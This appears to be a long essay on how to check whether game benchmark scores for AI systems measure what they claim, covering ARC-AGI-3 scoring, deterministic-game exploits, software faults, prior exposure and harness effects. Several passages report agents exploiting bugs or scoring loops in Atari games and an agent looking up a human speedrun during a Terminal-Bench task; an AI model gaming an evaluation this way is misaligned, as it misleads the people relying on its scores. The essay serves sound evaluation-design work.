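Very low scores are even harder to interpret, because agents with different abilities can earn nearly the same score. The best model listed at the launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. If every game had six levels, an agent could score about that much by finishing only the first level of one game in ten, using as many actions as people need. Another agent could score almost the same by finishing only the first level of every game, using three times as many actions as people need.

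At the launch, ARC Prize contrasted people, who can solve 100% of the games, with AI systems, which score below 1%. This comparison is easy to misread in a similar way. For the human figure, a game counts as solved if at least two people finished it, however many moves they took, while the AI figure falls with every extra move. Both figures can be correct, but the gap between them doesn't show how much better people are.

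ARC Prize argues that the plain ratio would be too generous. An agent that took twice as many actions as people would get 50%, which would make it harder to distinguish a nearly human player from a clearly worse one. Squaring penalises players that blindly try many options, while still giving them a little credit. *ARC-AGI-3* also cites a robotics measure, Success weighted by Path Length, as the inspiration for the formula. That measure combines whether a robot reached its destination with how direct its route was. It is a good precedent for counting actions but not for squaring, because it uses the plain ratio.

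The argument about blind trial and error is reasonable, but the official test already limits trial and error by stopping an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Squaring the ratio also makes that limit look less important than it is. Without the limit, an agent that needed six times as many actions as a human would score only 2.8% on the level, which ARC Prize considers negligible. It would score 17% with the plain ratio and get full credit on a count of finished levels.

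Whether squaring is right depends on the claim. It suits the claim that an AI system learns new games as efficiently as people do, because an agent that needs twice as many moves clearly doesn't. The number of levels finished is a better measure of whether a system can work out unfamiliar games at all. ARC Prize's documentation lists completion and efficiency as separate criteria, and publishing both next to the combined score would let readers use whichever they need. The choice matters less near the top of the scale, because a system can only score close to 100% by finishing nearly everything in about as few moves as people.

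## Checking for predictable games and software faults

Even with a sound scoring rule, a player can score well in a deterministic game without paying attention to it. In such a game, the same inputs from the same start always give the same result, so anyone who has found a winning series of moves can repeat it. A tester can check for this by recording a good run and feeding the same inputs into a new game. If the run succeeds again, a high score may come from memory rather than the judgement the tester wanted to measure.

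### Why memorised routes worked in *Pac-Man*

In *Pac-Man*, which Namco released in 1980, the player steers a yellow disc called Pac-Man around a maze and eats 244 dots while four ghosts give chase. The ghosts follow fixed rules, though they seem unpredictable. *The Pac-Man Dossier* (Pittman, 2015) explains that the red ghost heads for the square Pac-Man is on, and the pink ghost usually aims four squares ahead of him. A player who moves in exactly the same way each time therefore meets the ghosts in the same places.

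One part of the game does use random numbers. Four large dots turn the ghosts blue for a few seconds, and blue ghosts pick a random direction at each junction. But the game gets its random numbers from a formula that always produces the same series from the same starting number, or seed. *Pac-Man* goes back to the same seed at the start of every level and after every lost life, so the random wandering also repeats.

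Pac-Man players worked out safe routes, which they called patterns, and memorised them. Following a pattern takes precision, because Pac-Man moves faster around a corner if the player turns a few pixels early, and each pixel of delay puts him a sixtieth of a second behind. Only some patterns still work after a small mistake.

Patterns were especially valuable because every level after the 21st is identical until level 256, where a fault garbles the maze. Each of these 234 identical levels is worth up to 12,600 points, with 2,600 for the dots and 5,000 for each of two fruits. Together they are worth up to 2,948,400 points, or 88% of the perfect score of 3,333,360. A player can therefore earn most of a perfect score by repeating one memorised route for hours.

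A score earned by following memorized patterns is good evidence of memory, precise control and stamina, but weak evidence that the player can anticipate the ghosts' movements. Pittman notes that many players who rely on patterns don't know how to escape once they make a mistake. To measure the ability to anticipate the ghosts, a tester could start players mid-level with the ghosts in unfamiliar places and count the dots they clear.

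The sequel, *Ms. Pac-Man*, made patterns much less useful with a small change. According to Set Side B's *What's So Random About Ms. Pac-Man*, the ghosts begin each level by heading for randomly chosen corners, and the player can't easily influence the choice. This random phase is short, but it leaves the ghosts out of the positions a memorised route depends on. The fruit and its path through the maze also vary. *Pac-Man* had random numbers too, but they were the same in every game, so they didn't stop players from using patterns.

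### Working out *NetHack*'s random numbers

Using a new seed for each game doesn't help if players can work out the seed. *NetHack* used to take its seed from the computer's clock, so two games started in the same second had the same dungeon. TAEB's *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* (2009) describes how one player exploited this on nethack.alt.org, the main public server. The player generated thousands of first levels at home until one contained a wand of wishing, which can give its owner almost any item. The player then started a game on the server at the matching second and got the same level. The player did this only as a demonstration, and died three times in one day by kicking such wands.

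The server's administrators responded by choosing the seed at random. Another player, Adeon, then showed that players could still work it out by watching enough random events in the game. In March 2009 the administrators also began replacing the seed during play, before anyone could observe enough of these events.

Years later, a team won *NetHack* on the same server in 7 minutes 15 seconds with a character called SWAGGINZZZ. NetHackWiki's *Random number generator* gives the version as 3.6.1, which NetHack's release notes date to April 2018, so the win can't be earlier than that. Among wins without a seed chosen beforehand, the fastest listed in NetHackWiki's *Speed ascension* took 52 minutes.

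*SWAGGINZZZ*, by team member pellsson, explains how they did it. *NetHack* had 2³² possible seeds, or about 4.3 billion. The team chose to play a tourist, a character whose starting gold, darts and food are random. They generated the starting possessions and attributes for every seed and stored the results in a sorted table of about 100 gigabytes. Since each comparison rules out half of the remaining entries, the team needed at most 32 comparisons to find the seed of a game on the server.

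They then used what they knew to get wishes. Drinking from a fountain occasionally grants a wish, depending on the next random number. Walking into a wall uses up a random number but takes no time in the game. When the character stood between a fountain and a wall, the team's program could walk it into the wall until the next number would grant a wish, and then have it drink. The program tested each step on copies of the game and kept only the moves that worked. This gave the character 90 wishes. A person had spent the first six minutes looking for a suitable fountain, and the program finished the rest of the game in about one minute.

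The win shows impressive programming skill, but it is very weak evidence of how well the team plays *NetHack* when they don't know what will happen next. A leaderboard that counted only turns would barely have revealed anything unusual. SWAGGINZZZ took 2,087 turns, only 43 fewer than another win on NetHackWiki's list, because the rules made it nearly impossible to win in under 2,000. The real time and the character's repeated walking into a wall were much clearer signs.

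The server's earlier fixes should have made this harder. A random seed gave little protection once the team could list every possible seed in a table. Replacing the seed during play would have made their predictions wrong, so that fix evidently wasn't working in this game. Testers therefore need to repeat such checks whenever the software changes. Lengthening the seed from 32 to 64 bits would also help, because the table would then need about 4.3 billion times as many entries.

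### The Atari program that only remembered

The Arcade Learning Environment was originally deterministic, meaning that the same actions always produced the same result. Some of its developers wrote a program called the Brute to show how much this mattered. The Brute records every series of actions it has tried and the points each one earned. It then repeats the best series so far, with an occasional random action that might lead to a higher score. Because the game responds the same way each time, the Brute doesn't need to interpret the screen.

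This crude method beat the best learning program of the time on 45 of 55 games in one early evaluation. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* proposes a remedy called sticky actions, in which the game sometimes ignores the player's new action and repeats the previous one. The researchers set the probability of a repeat at 0.25 for each frame and compared the Brute with DQN, a program from DeepMind that learns from the screen with a neural network. They trained both programs separately with and without sticky actions, for 50 million frames each time, or more than nine days of continuous play.

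| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. With sticky actions, it lost 96% of its score on *Asterix* and 90% on *Space Invaders*, while DQN's scores hardly changed. A third program, which learned from a hand-designed description of the shapes on the screen, lost between 1% and 19%. Even a player that reacts to what it sees can be expected to lose some of its score, since its controls have become less reliable, but the Brute's losses were far too large to explain that way.

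A short calculation shows why memorised sequences fail. Suppose a player has memorised 20 actions, each different from the one before. Each action has a 0.75 chance of taking effect at once, so the chance that the whole sequence goes exactly as planned is

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.0032

or about 1 in 315. With 100 such actions it falls to about 1 in 3 trillion. A repeat does no harm when the next action is the same as the last, so a sequence with fewer changes is safer. If the 20 actions consist of five different moves held for four frames each, only the five changes can go wrong, and the sequence survives 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the time. A tester should therefore count the changes of action when estimating how much protection sticky actions give.

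Sticky actions interfere much less with players who watch the screen, because the delays are short. The probability that the old action repeats exactly *k* times before the new one takes effect is 0.25*ᵏ* × 0.75. (The paper prints this formula with the two probabilities swapped.) A new action takes effect at once 75% of the time and arrives three or more frames late less than 2% of the time. The player can also choose a different action during a delay. In *Q\*bert*, where a creature hops around a pyramid and dies if it jumps off the edge, a player can cancel a dangerous move before the creature reaches the edge.

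Other researchers have tried random starts, but these protect less well. One version makes the player wait for a random number of frames before the game begins. If the wait is from 0 to 30 frames, there are only 31 openings to memorise, and everything after the opening is still deterministic. In *Freeway* the wait makes no difference. Another version starts from random points in a recorded human game. This tests a wider range of situations, but scores from different starting points may not be comparable. For example, a player who joins a game of *Pong* near the end can't score the full 21 points.

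Replacing some actions with random ones disrupts memorised sequences, but it can also make a careful player walk off a ledge. Sticky actions are a reasonable compromise, and the Arcade Learning Environment's current ready-made games repeat the previous action with probability 0.25 by default. Researchers can turn this setting off, so anyone comparing two Atari scores should check that both used it.

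### When the software itself is wrong

Players can also benefit from software faults. Pittman describes one in *Pac-Man* that lets the player pass through a ghost. The game registers a collision only when Pac-Man and a ghost are on the same square, so if they swap squares within the same sixtieth of a second, Pac-Man survives. Some players built this into their patterns.

Another *Pac-Man* fault keeps three ghosts locked in their pen. After the player loses a life, the game counts the dots eaten and releases one ghost when the count reaches exactly 7, another at 17 and the orange ghost at 32, when it also turns the counter off. But a ghost also leaves if the player stops eating for a few seconds. If the player uses this to get the orange ghost out early, the counter doesn't turn off at 32. It then can't release ghosts that return to the pen later, because it has already passed their numbers,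 and they stay there as long as the player keeps eating regularly.

A tester could easily miss this fault, because triggering it requires a lost life, a deliberate pause and a particular order of events. Someone reading the code would be more likely to notice that the game checks only whether the count equals 32, not whether it has gone past 32. Watching the game would also help, since three ghosts that never leave their pen are hard to overlook.

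AI programs find such faults because they try huge numbers of unusual actions. *Back to Basics* (Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, 2018) used evolution strategies to play Atari games. This method makes many slightly different copies of a neural network, lets each one play, and combines the best into a starting point for the next round. In *Q\*bert*, one of the resulting players finished the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink and the score rose quickly to nearly a million points, when the game should have moved on to the next level.

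The researchers could describe the fault from watching the player but couldn't explain it. The *Revisiting* paper also mentions that a perfectly timed series of actions can trigger bugs in *Q\*bert*. Timing probably mattered here too, because the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games that began under different conditions.

That split is a useful warning sign. If the scores had been 5,000 in each of the 22 ordinary games and a million in each of the other eight, the average would have been about 270,000, which is far from the score in any of the games. Testers should therefore look at the individual scores and watch a game from each group. Sticky actions can make a fault that needs exact timing harder to exploit, but neither they nor a score cap like ARC-AGI-3's removes the fault.

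Whether an exploit involves a fault affects how to fix it, as *Q\*bert* also shows. Another player in the same experiment lured an enemy into following it off the pyramid. The player lost a life but earned enough points for killing the enemy to win the life back, then repeated the process. This was a scoring loop like the one in *CoastRunners*, and the software worked as programmed. Changing the points would stop the loop, but fixing the blinking platforms requires a repair to the program.

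A smaller advantage can be harder to spot. Also in 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen of OpenAI trained a program to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground maze. The program learned from one recorded human game. It first practised from a point near the end of the recording, then moved to a slightly earlier point once it could match the person's score. It eventually scored 74,500 points, compared with the person's 71,500.

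During the program's run, a key it had already taken appeared again. Salimans and Chen attributed this to a flaw in the emulator and identified the moment in their video of the run. The program also collected more diamonds than the person did, so the flaw doesn't necessarily explain its 3,000-point lead. To find out how much the key contributed, someone would have to fix the flaw and run the program again.

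It also matters whether a fault comes from the original game or from the emulator. If human players set their scores on a real console and the AI program plays on a faulty emulator, the program can exploit a fault that the people could not. Repeating the winning inputs on a second emulator, or on the console itself, can help show where the fault comes from.

AI can now find faults by examining a game's code as well as by playing it. GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue searched for faults in *NetHack* and within a few hours found a way to crash the game at any moment. Thacker used this in 2026 to duplicate items, because a crash at the right point while changing levels left the same item both on the floor and in the player's pack. Other players noticed the large number of wishes that resulted and told the developers, who fixed the bug. Thacker still reached 29,926,212 points with the items already collected,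 and the score was allowed to stand on the server. Benchmark developers can run the same kind of search on their own code before they publish scores.

### Letting others attack the benchmark first

The ARC Prize Foundation let outsiders look for weaknesses in ARC-AGI-3 well before its launch. In July 2025 it released three preview games, kept three more private, and held a 30-day contest for AI agents. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that the foundation received 12 entries and tested eight of them on the private games.

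| Entry | Main method | Score | Levels finished | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StochasticGoose | Learns which actions change the screen | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps the screens it has seen | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps the screens it has seen | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |
| Fluxonian | Uses a language model that writes code | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |

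The winner, StochasticGoose, used about 14,000 actions for every level it finished. ARC Prize listed its method as "Smart Random". A neural network learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and the agent tried those more often. In one public game, it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned where clicking had an effect. It had no plan for winning, but because it avoided useless actions, it found solutions by chance much sooner than it would have by acting completely at random.

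The order of the entries depends on how success is measured. The contest ranked them by levels finished and used the number of actions to break ties. Ranking them by score, which rewarded efficiency, would have put Fluxonian second. Scores from the preview aren't comparable with those from the launch, because ARC Prize began squaring the ratio of human to AI actions only after the preview.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) compared several methods with a limit of 4,000 actions per game. An agent that acted at random finished six levels of the private games. Fluxonian, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had finished five in the official test. The difference is too small to mean much, especially as the language model's result came from a single run. But a player that tries to reason should score higher than a random one in games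 meant to test reasoning, and here it did not.

Their own entry, Explore It Till You Solve It, depended on the games being deterministic. It stored each screen it reached as a point on a map and each action as a link between two points. After trying all the promising actions on one screen, it took the shortest known route to a screen with actions left to try. During the contest, a fault in its code sometimes trapped it in a cycle of restarts. After they fixed the fault, it finished a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games. Rudakov and colleagues acknowledge that the method would fail in a game with random events, because a link on the map would no longer reliably lead to the same place.

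ARC Prize acknowledged that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the automatic checks it used on the games in the full benchmark. One check plays at random for up to 50,000 steps to make sure no level is trivially easy to finish by accident, and a stricter version runs for a million steps on the levels after the tutorial. Another million-step run covers all the levels and looks for crashes, damaged pictures and other rare faults. The software also replays recorded wins and losses to confirm that the same actions still give the same results.

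The developers also build a map of each level, much as Rudakov and colleagues' agent did. They start from the opening position, try the available actions and merge routes that lead to the same position. The map lets them calculate how likely a random player is to win, or at least find bounds on that probability when the level is too large to map completely. They set a limit of one win in 10,000 tries. A random player wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, far more often than the limit allows, but ARC Prize accepts that on a tutorial level.

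A random player may still beat a level that passes this limit, because it may get many tries. Suppose a level is a lock with four buttons that opens when the player enters the correct sequence of seven presses, and resets after each wrong sequence. A random player has a 1 in 4⁷, or 1 in 16,384, chance on each try, so the level passes. The preview contest allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, enough for about 13,700 tries. A random player who used them all on this lock would have a 57% chance of opening it.

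The official test limits an agent to five times the human number of actions, which makes such luck much less likely. If a typical person needs 20 presses to work out the lock and open it, an agent gets 100 presses, or 14 complete tries. Its chance of opening the lock at random falls below 1 in 1,000. The limit on lucky wins therefore works only when combined with a limit on actions.

Completely random play is also a weaker test than the program that won the contest. Suppose a player must click two particular objects in the right order, and each fills one cell of a 4,096-cell grid. A player who clicks anywhere at random has about a 1 in 17 million chance of getting both clicks right. If only ten cells respond to clicks, a player who has learned which ones they are and clicks among them at random has a 1 in 100 chance. The level would pass a test with random clicks, but an agent like StochasticGoose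 would still beat it quickly. StochasticGoose's code is public, so testers can run it on each new game before release.

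## Checking for preparation and prior exposure

A game that resists luck and repetition can still give a misleading score if the player has seen it before. Someone who has practised a level, or a model that has read a guide to it, can finish it quickly without working anything out. The game then tests recall rather than learning, and the score doesn't show which one it measured.

### Why only the first run counts

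In the month after the ARC-AGI-3 preview opened, more than 1,200 people played its three public games over 3,900 times. Some kept replaying until they found the shortest route through every level. ARC Prize therefore counts only a person's first run at a game and compares it with an AI system's first run.

On a first run, a player spends some moves finding out how the game works and others carrying out a plan. Practice makes the exploratory moves unnecessary. Suppose the shortest solution to a level takes 12 moves and a typical newcomer needs 30. Most of the 18 extra moves go towards learning the rules, which is the part ARC Prize wants to measure. A repeat player can skip them and finish in 12. Under RHAE this player would get the maximum of 115%, because (30/12)² is 6.25, or 625%, far above the cap. A player who had memorised the 12 moves without understanding them would get the same score.

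It is hard to prove that a run is someone's first. The ARC-AGI-3 preview linked runs to accounts, but people could play anonymously before logging in, so ARC Prize did not use these runs for official scores. Instead, it set the baseline for the full benchmark by testing people at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that each person had one attempt at each game and could not go back to a level they had finished.

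Even there, people got through about nine games in a 90-minute session. By the ninth, they had probably noticed that the first level teaches the controls and that later levels combine earlier ideas. They already had experience with this kind of game, even though the ninth game itself was new to them. The difference between a new game and a new kind of game also matters when testing software.

### Tailoring software to known games

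A system is overfitted when it does well on the material its developers worked with and much worse on anything else. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two forms of overfitting. In task-specific overfitting, developers build or adjust a system using knowledge of the particular games it will be tested on. ARC Prize's replay program is the extreme case. In domain-specific overfitting, developers prepare a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on thousands of imitation games or by writing useful strategies into its harness. Unlike the replay program, a system trained on imitations may do well on new ARC-AGI-3 games, but it may still fail at any other kind of game.

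A score on known games can't show whether an agent was tailored to them or learned them by playing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own results, includes an entry from ARC Prize itself with "maximum human intelligence built into an agent harness", which scores 95.3% on the public games. Three agents that keep revising their ideas about the rules as they play score between 99% and 100% on the same games. People did the thinking for the first entry and software did it for the other three, but the scores alone don't show this.

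Before the launch, ARC Prize ran an experiment that comes closer to separating the two. It paid researchers to build harnesses using only three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). Fox and colleagues at Duke University, who later built the searchable log for *NetHack*, built one known as the Duke harness. It let a model write Python code to look through its own past moves, and it solved all three games in about as many moves as people need.

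ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses on games their designers have seen does not carry over to games they have not seen.

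These two results don't really support that conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the 97.1% is a success on an unseen game. The comparison shows that the harness's benefit is unpredictable, which is a good reason not to judge it by a few games. It doesn't show that the benefit is limited to familiar games. ARC Prize also concluded that reading the screen was not what held the model back. That is more convincing, at least for TR87, because the model could not have scored 97.1% if it couldn't read the screen.

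Later work suggests that BP35 was hard but not beyond this general approach. Fox and colleagues ran a newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5, with their later harness, and the best of up to two attempts at each public game averaged 97.4%. Since no game can score above 100%, BP35 must have scored at least 35% even if the other 24 games were perfect. BP35 cost $298 to run, while the average game in a full run cost about $60. By the time of these runs, though, the public games had been available for months, and two of the models Fox and colleagues tested were released after the games. The high average is therefore weak evidence of performance on new games.

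The company Symbolica also built a harness that solved all three of the original games. On the day the full benchmark came out, Symbolica (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 with this harness had completed 7 of the 25 public games and 113 of their 182 levels. If the seven included the three original games, it completed only 4 of the 22 new ones. But the model scored 36.08% overall with the harness and 0.25% without it. The harness clearly helped on new games, though solving all three original games had made it look much more reliable than it was.

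### What the private games can show

ARC Prize keeps most of its games private to limit this kind of tailoring. Of the 110 private games, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. The fully private set is for the annual contest, and only a few partners have access to it. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, which gave developers plenty to train on.

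ARC-AGI-3 also has two leaderboards. The official one leaves out scores on the public games, because nobody can check whether a system's designers used those games. It is meant for general-purpose models not specially prepared for the benchmark, though it now also reports results with provider-specific settings. The community leaderboard accepts specialised harnesses, and its ARC-AGI-3 entries are self-reported scores on the public games. ARC Prize warns readers not to treat those scores as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

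A gap between a system's public and private scores can reflect a difference in difficulty as well as prior exposure. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues give GPT-5.6 Sol's scores without their harness as 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the private ones. The model came out after the public games, so it may have seen them in training. But ARC Prize deliberately made the private games harder, for people as well as for AI, so even a model with no prior exposure would be expected to score lower on them.

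Testers could estimate how much harder the private games are by comparing the scores of a model older than the games on the two sets. Opus 4.6 was already available at the launch, and it scored 0.25% on the public set and 0.50% on the semi-private one. These scores are so close to zero that the difference between them is almost no evidence of which set is harder.

Human results are a better guide to whether a model has been exposed to the public levels. Suppose newcomers finish 80% of the public levels and 60% of the private ones. A model that also drops from 80% to 60% shows no sign of exposure, but a drop from 80% to 20% needs another explanation, and exposure is one possibility. The tester should compare the share of levels finished rather than RHAE, which already adjusts for how many moves people needed.

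According to ARC Prize, the developer of forge, which took third place in an early round of the 2026 contest, found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict a system's place on the contest leaderboard. Developers who keep only the changes that help on public games may be making their systems worse at other games.

### Learning new games or preparing for the genre

The contest is a much stricter test than the community leaderboard. Systems play undisclosed games on a single graphics processor for up to nine hours, with no internet connection, so they can't look anything up or use a large commercial model. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes SARBLOH, an entry that scored 16.53% under these conditions.

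The best systems did far better. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. On Kaggle, which hosts the contest, "public" means that everyone can see the scores while the contest is running, not that anyone can see the games. Kaggle normally ranks the final results on a separate set of games, so these two scores don't show which system was better.

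A system that had only memorised the 25 public games could not have scored above 70% here. The results also weaken ARC Prize's earlier view that specialised systems don't generalise to unseen games. They don't show whether the systems are good at learning in general or only well prepared for ARC-AGI-3.

Some of their methods look like real learning. Frieder's agents test guesses about a game's rules with short series of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files. The system doesn't adjust its neural network on the test games, so anything it learns about a game has to be in those files or in its recent history. Tufa Labs won the early round, which ended in June, with an agent that writes and runs its own code. The team found that adding hand-made tools lowered the agent's performance. If the agent had depended on its designers' knowledge of the genre, those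 tools should have helped.

Other methods are plainly preparation. Reki, the runner-up in June, used fixed rules that favoured clicking on small, unusually coloured shapes that looked like buttons. Those rules came from a person who knew what tends to be clickable in these games. One of the entries Frieder selected switched after six hours to a version of the model trained further by reinforcement learning. Such training can teach habits that suit the genre even if it never includes a test game.

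When a team's contest score rises after a change, the team also learns something about the hidden games without seeing them. Across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries, or about 12 per team. Feedback from these scores is one reason to base the final ranking on games that were not used for earlier scores.

The best reading is that these systems do learn the rules of each new game, and that people prepared them to learn games of this kind. That supports the fairly strong claim that a system on one processor can work out most unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 levels without help. To support a claim about unfamiliar games in general, someone would have to run the same system, unchanged, on a different kind of game. Fox and colleagues did something similar with their log, which helped in both ARC-AGI-3 and *NetHack*. But as they point out, a model has probably learned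 *NetHack*'s conventions already, so this result shows that the log is useful in another genre but not that the model can learn a genre from nothing.

Leading commercial models raise the same issue on a larger scale. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could prepare a model for the earlier ARC puzzles without seeing any private ones. The model invents new puzzles and tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process, possibly for millions of puzzles. Eventually almost any private puzzle resembles one the model has practised. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

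GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, which it can't have memorised unless they leaked. ARC Prize reports that in another run with the same harness, the model used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. These results are excellent evidence that it can learn new games of this type, but the score can't show how much the model had practised on similar games.

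### Models that know a game from text

A language model's training data may include game transcripts and forum posts as well as guides, and the model's written reasoning sometimes reveals this. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are coloured grids that a model receives as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. The benchmark uses those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This is strong evidence that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but much weaker evidence that the model knew the answers to the private ones, because knowing which colour each number stands for isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

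Games with a lot of dialogue are especially vulnerable to prior exposure. lmgame-Bench, a 2025 benchmark made up of well-known video games, includes *Ace Attorney*, in which the player is a defence lawyer who has to catch witnesses contradicting themselves. The dialogue is the same every time, and transcripts are available online. lmgame-Bench compared the models' text with the transcripts and found that models whose text was more similar also tended to play better. This correlation disappeared after the names and background details were rewritten.

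Memory is a plausible explanation, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it. A more capable model might both remember more text and reason better, without using the remembered text to win. The rewriting could also remove the correlation by making every model's text equally unlike the transcripts. A more direct test would change the names, keep the contradictions the same, and check whether a model's own score falls.

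An agent with internet access can look up a solution instead of remembering one. The AI company Poolside has reported that an agent looked up a human speedrun during a task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. This is sensible if the test is meant to show whether an agent can find and use information, but it defeats the purpose of testing whether the agent can work out a game, because the speedrunner has already done that. The tester has to decide before the run which ability the test is meant to show, and block the connection if outside help would spoil the result.

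Hiding a game's name makes it harder for a model to recall the game or search for information about it. ARC Prize gives its games four-character codes and keeps their informal names private, because a name could hint at the goal. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) also hides the code and the benchmark's name from the agent. But a model might still recognise a game by how it looks or responds to moves. Two of the models in that study came out after the public games, so the study treats its near-perfect scores as evidence about those games only.

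### How to test for prior knowledge

The most useful check is to compare a player's results on known games with its results on games it can't have seen. Testers who have no held-out games can write some, although matching the difficulty of the known games takes work. *Continual-ARC* (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 5.5 to write 28 games with ARC Prize's software, and kept 25. The model Kimi solved 28% of the levels in the new games and 28% in the public ones.

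That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection of games relied on Kimi's results. A second model, GLM-5.3 Flash, is a fairer check because it was not used in the selection. It solved 43% of the new levels and 40% of the public ones. When Kimi played again through its developer's own service, it solved 27% of the new levels and 33% of the public ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

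No person has played the new games, so nobody knows whether people find them as hard as the public games. Several are versions of well-known puzzles, which a model might recognise. Ten of the 25 games are held out, too few to detect a small effect. A system that had learned nothing could still appear to save 12% of its effort on those ten games, or to waste 14%.

The next check is to change a game's names and appearance while keeping its rules. The result can mislead if the change also makes the game easier. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games using short strings of text instead of grids, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, the same model had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the semi-private games were different and had a stricter scoring rule. But the text versions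 were almost certainly easier for the model, because they removed the need to interpret a picture and some of the spatial puzzles could not be translated exactly.

A better disguise changes the difficulty as little as possible. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a tester could swap the colours and mirror the board left to right. Every remembered position away from the centre line would then be wrong, but the rules would still work the same way. New players should try both versions, because an unlucky choice of colours can make an object hard to see.

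The last check is to search the logs, and any files the agent saved, for the game's real name, web addresses, and rules or maps from levels the player hasn't reached. ARC Prize records the moves and reasoning in each AI run. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it downloaded these records for every public game the two models had played. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), agents saved working code for 22 of the 25 public games, about 4,400 lines in all.

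The most important evidence is whether an agent states a rule before or after seeing it work. An agent that presses a switch, sees a door open and then writes down that switches open doors has learned the rule by playing. If it writes the rule before touching anything, it either knew the game or guessed correctly. One such guess is weak evidence of prior knowledge, but several in a row about unusual rules are hard to explain without it.

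| Result | What it would mean |
| --- | --- |
| The score falls on held-out games that newcomers find equally hard | The player, or its software, was prepared for the known games. The original score is not evidence of learning. |
| The score holds on held-out games but falls in a different genre | The player can learn new games of the first kind. The claim should go no further. |
| The score falls after a change of names and appearance that makes no difference to newcomers | The player probably relied on recognising the game. |
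| The score rises after the same change | The new version is easier for this player, and some recall may be hidden by the rise. |
| The log contains facts the player had no chance to learn | The player had prior knowledge or outside help, even if its score is the same on new games. |
| The scores hold and the log shows nothing unusual | The tester has found no sign of prior exposure, and the claim about learning is stronger. |

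A log that shows no sign of prior exposure is the weakest evidence among these results, because a model doesn't write down everything it uses. If the log conflicts with the results on held-out games, the tester should give more weight to the games. A model that recognises a famous game but plays unfamiliar ones equally well has shown that it doesn't need its memory of the famous game to play at that level.

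## Checking what the interface and harness add or take away

An interface can make a game easier, even for a player who has never seen it before. For example, a harness that draws a map spares the player from having to remember the way. An interface can also make the game harder by hiding details or throwing away what the player has learned. Because the score depends on both the player and the interface, a tester can separate their effects only by changing one while keeping the other the same.

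### AlphaStar's speed and its view of the map

*StarCraft II* players build armies and fight in real time. They often have to give orders in several places at once, so fast hands are an advantage. The usual measure of speed is actions per minute, which counts clicks and key presses.

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, while MaNa averaged about 390 and TLO 678. DeepMind published these figures in January 2019 and argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

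Critics such as the blogger Aleksi Pietikäinen replied that the average action rates were misleading. Professionals make many clicks that change nothing, partly to keep their fingers moving, and TLO's keyboard settings repeated commands automatically. AlphaStar's average also included long quiet periods, but in fights its rate sometimes passed 1,000 actions per minute. In one game against MaNa, it attacked from several sides with stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance, and pulled damaged ones out of danger one at a time.

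AlphaStar's existing speed limit allowed such bursts. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said the program could average at most 600 actions per minute over any 5 seconds, and 300 over a full minute. The 5-second limit allowed 50 actions, which AlphaStar didn't have to spread evenly. If it used 20 of them in the second that decided a fight, its rate for that second was 1,200 actions per minute.

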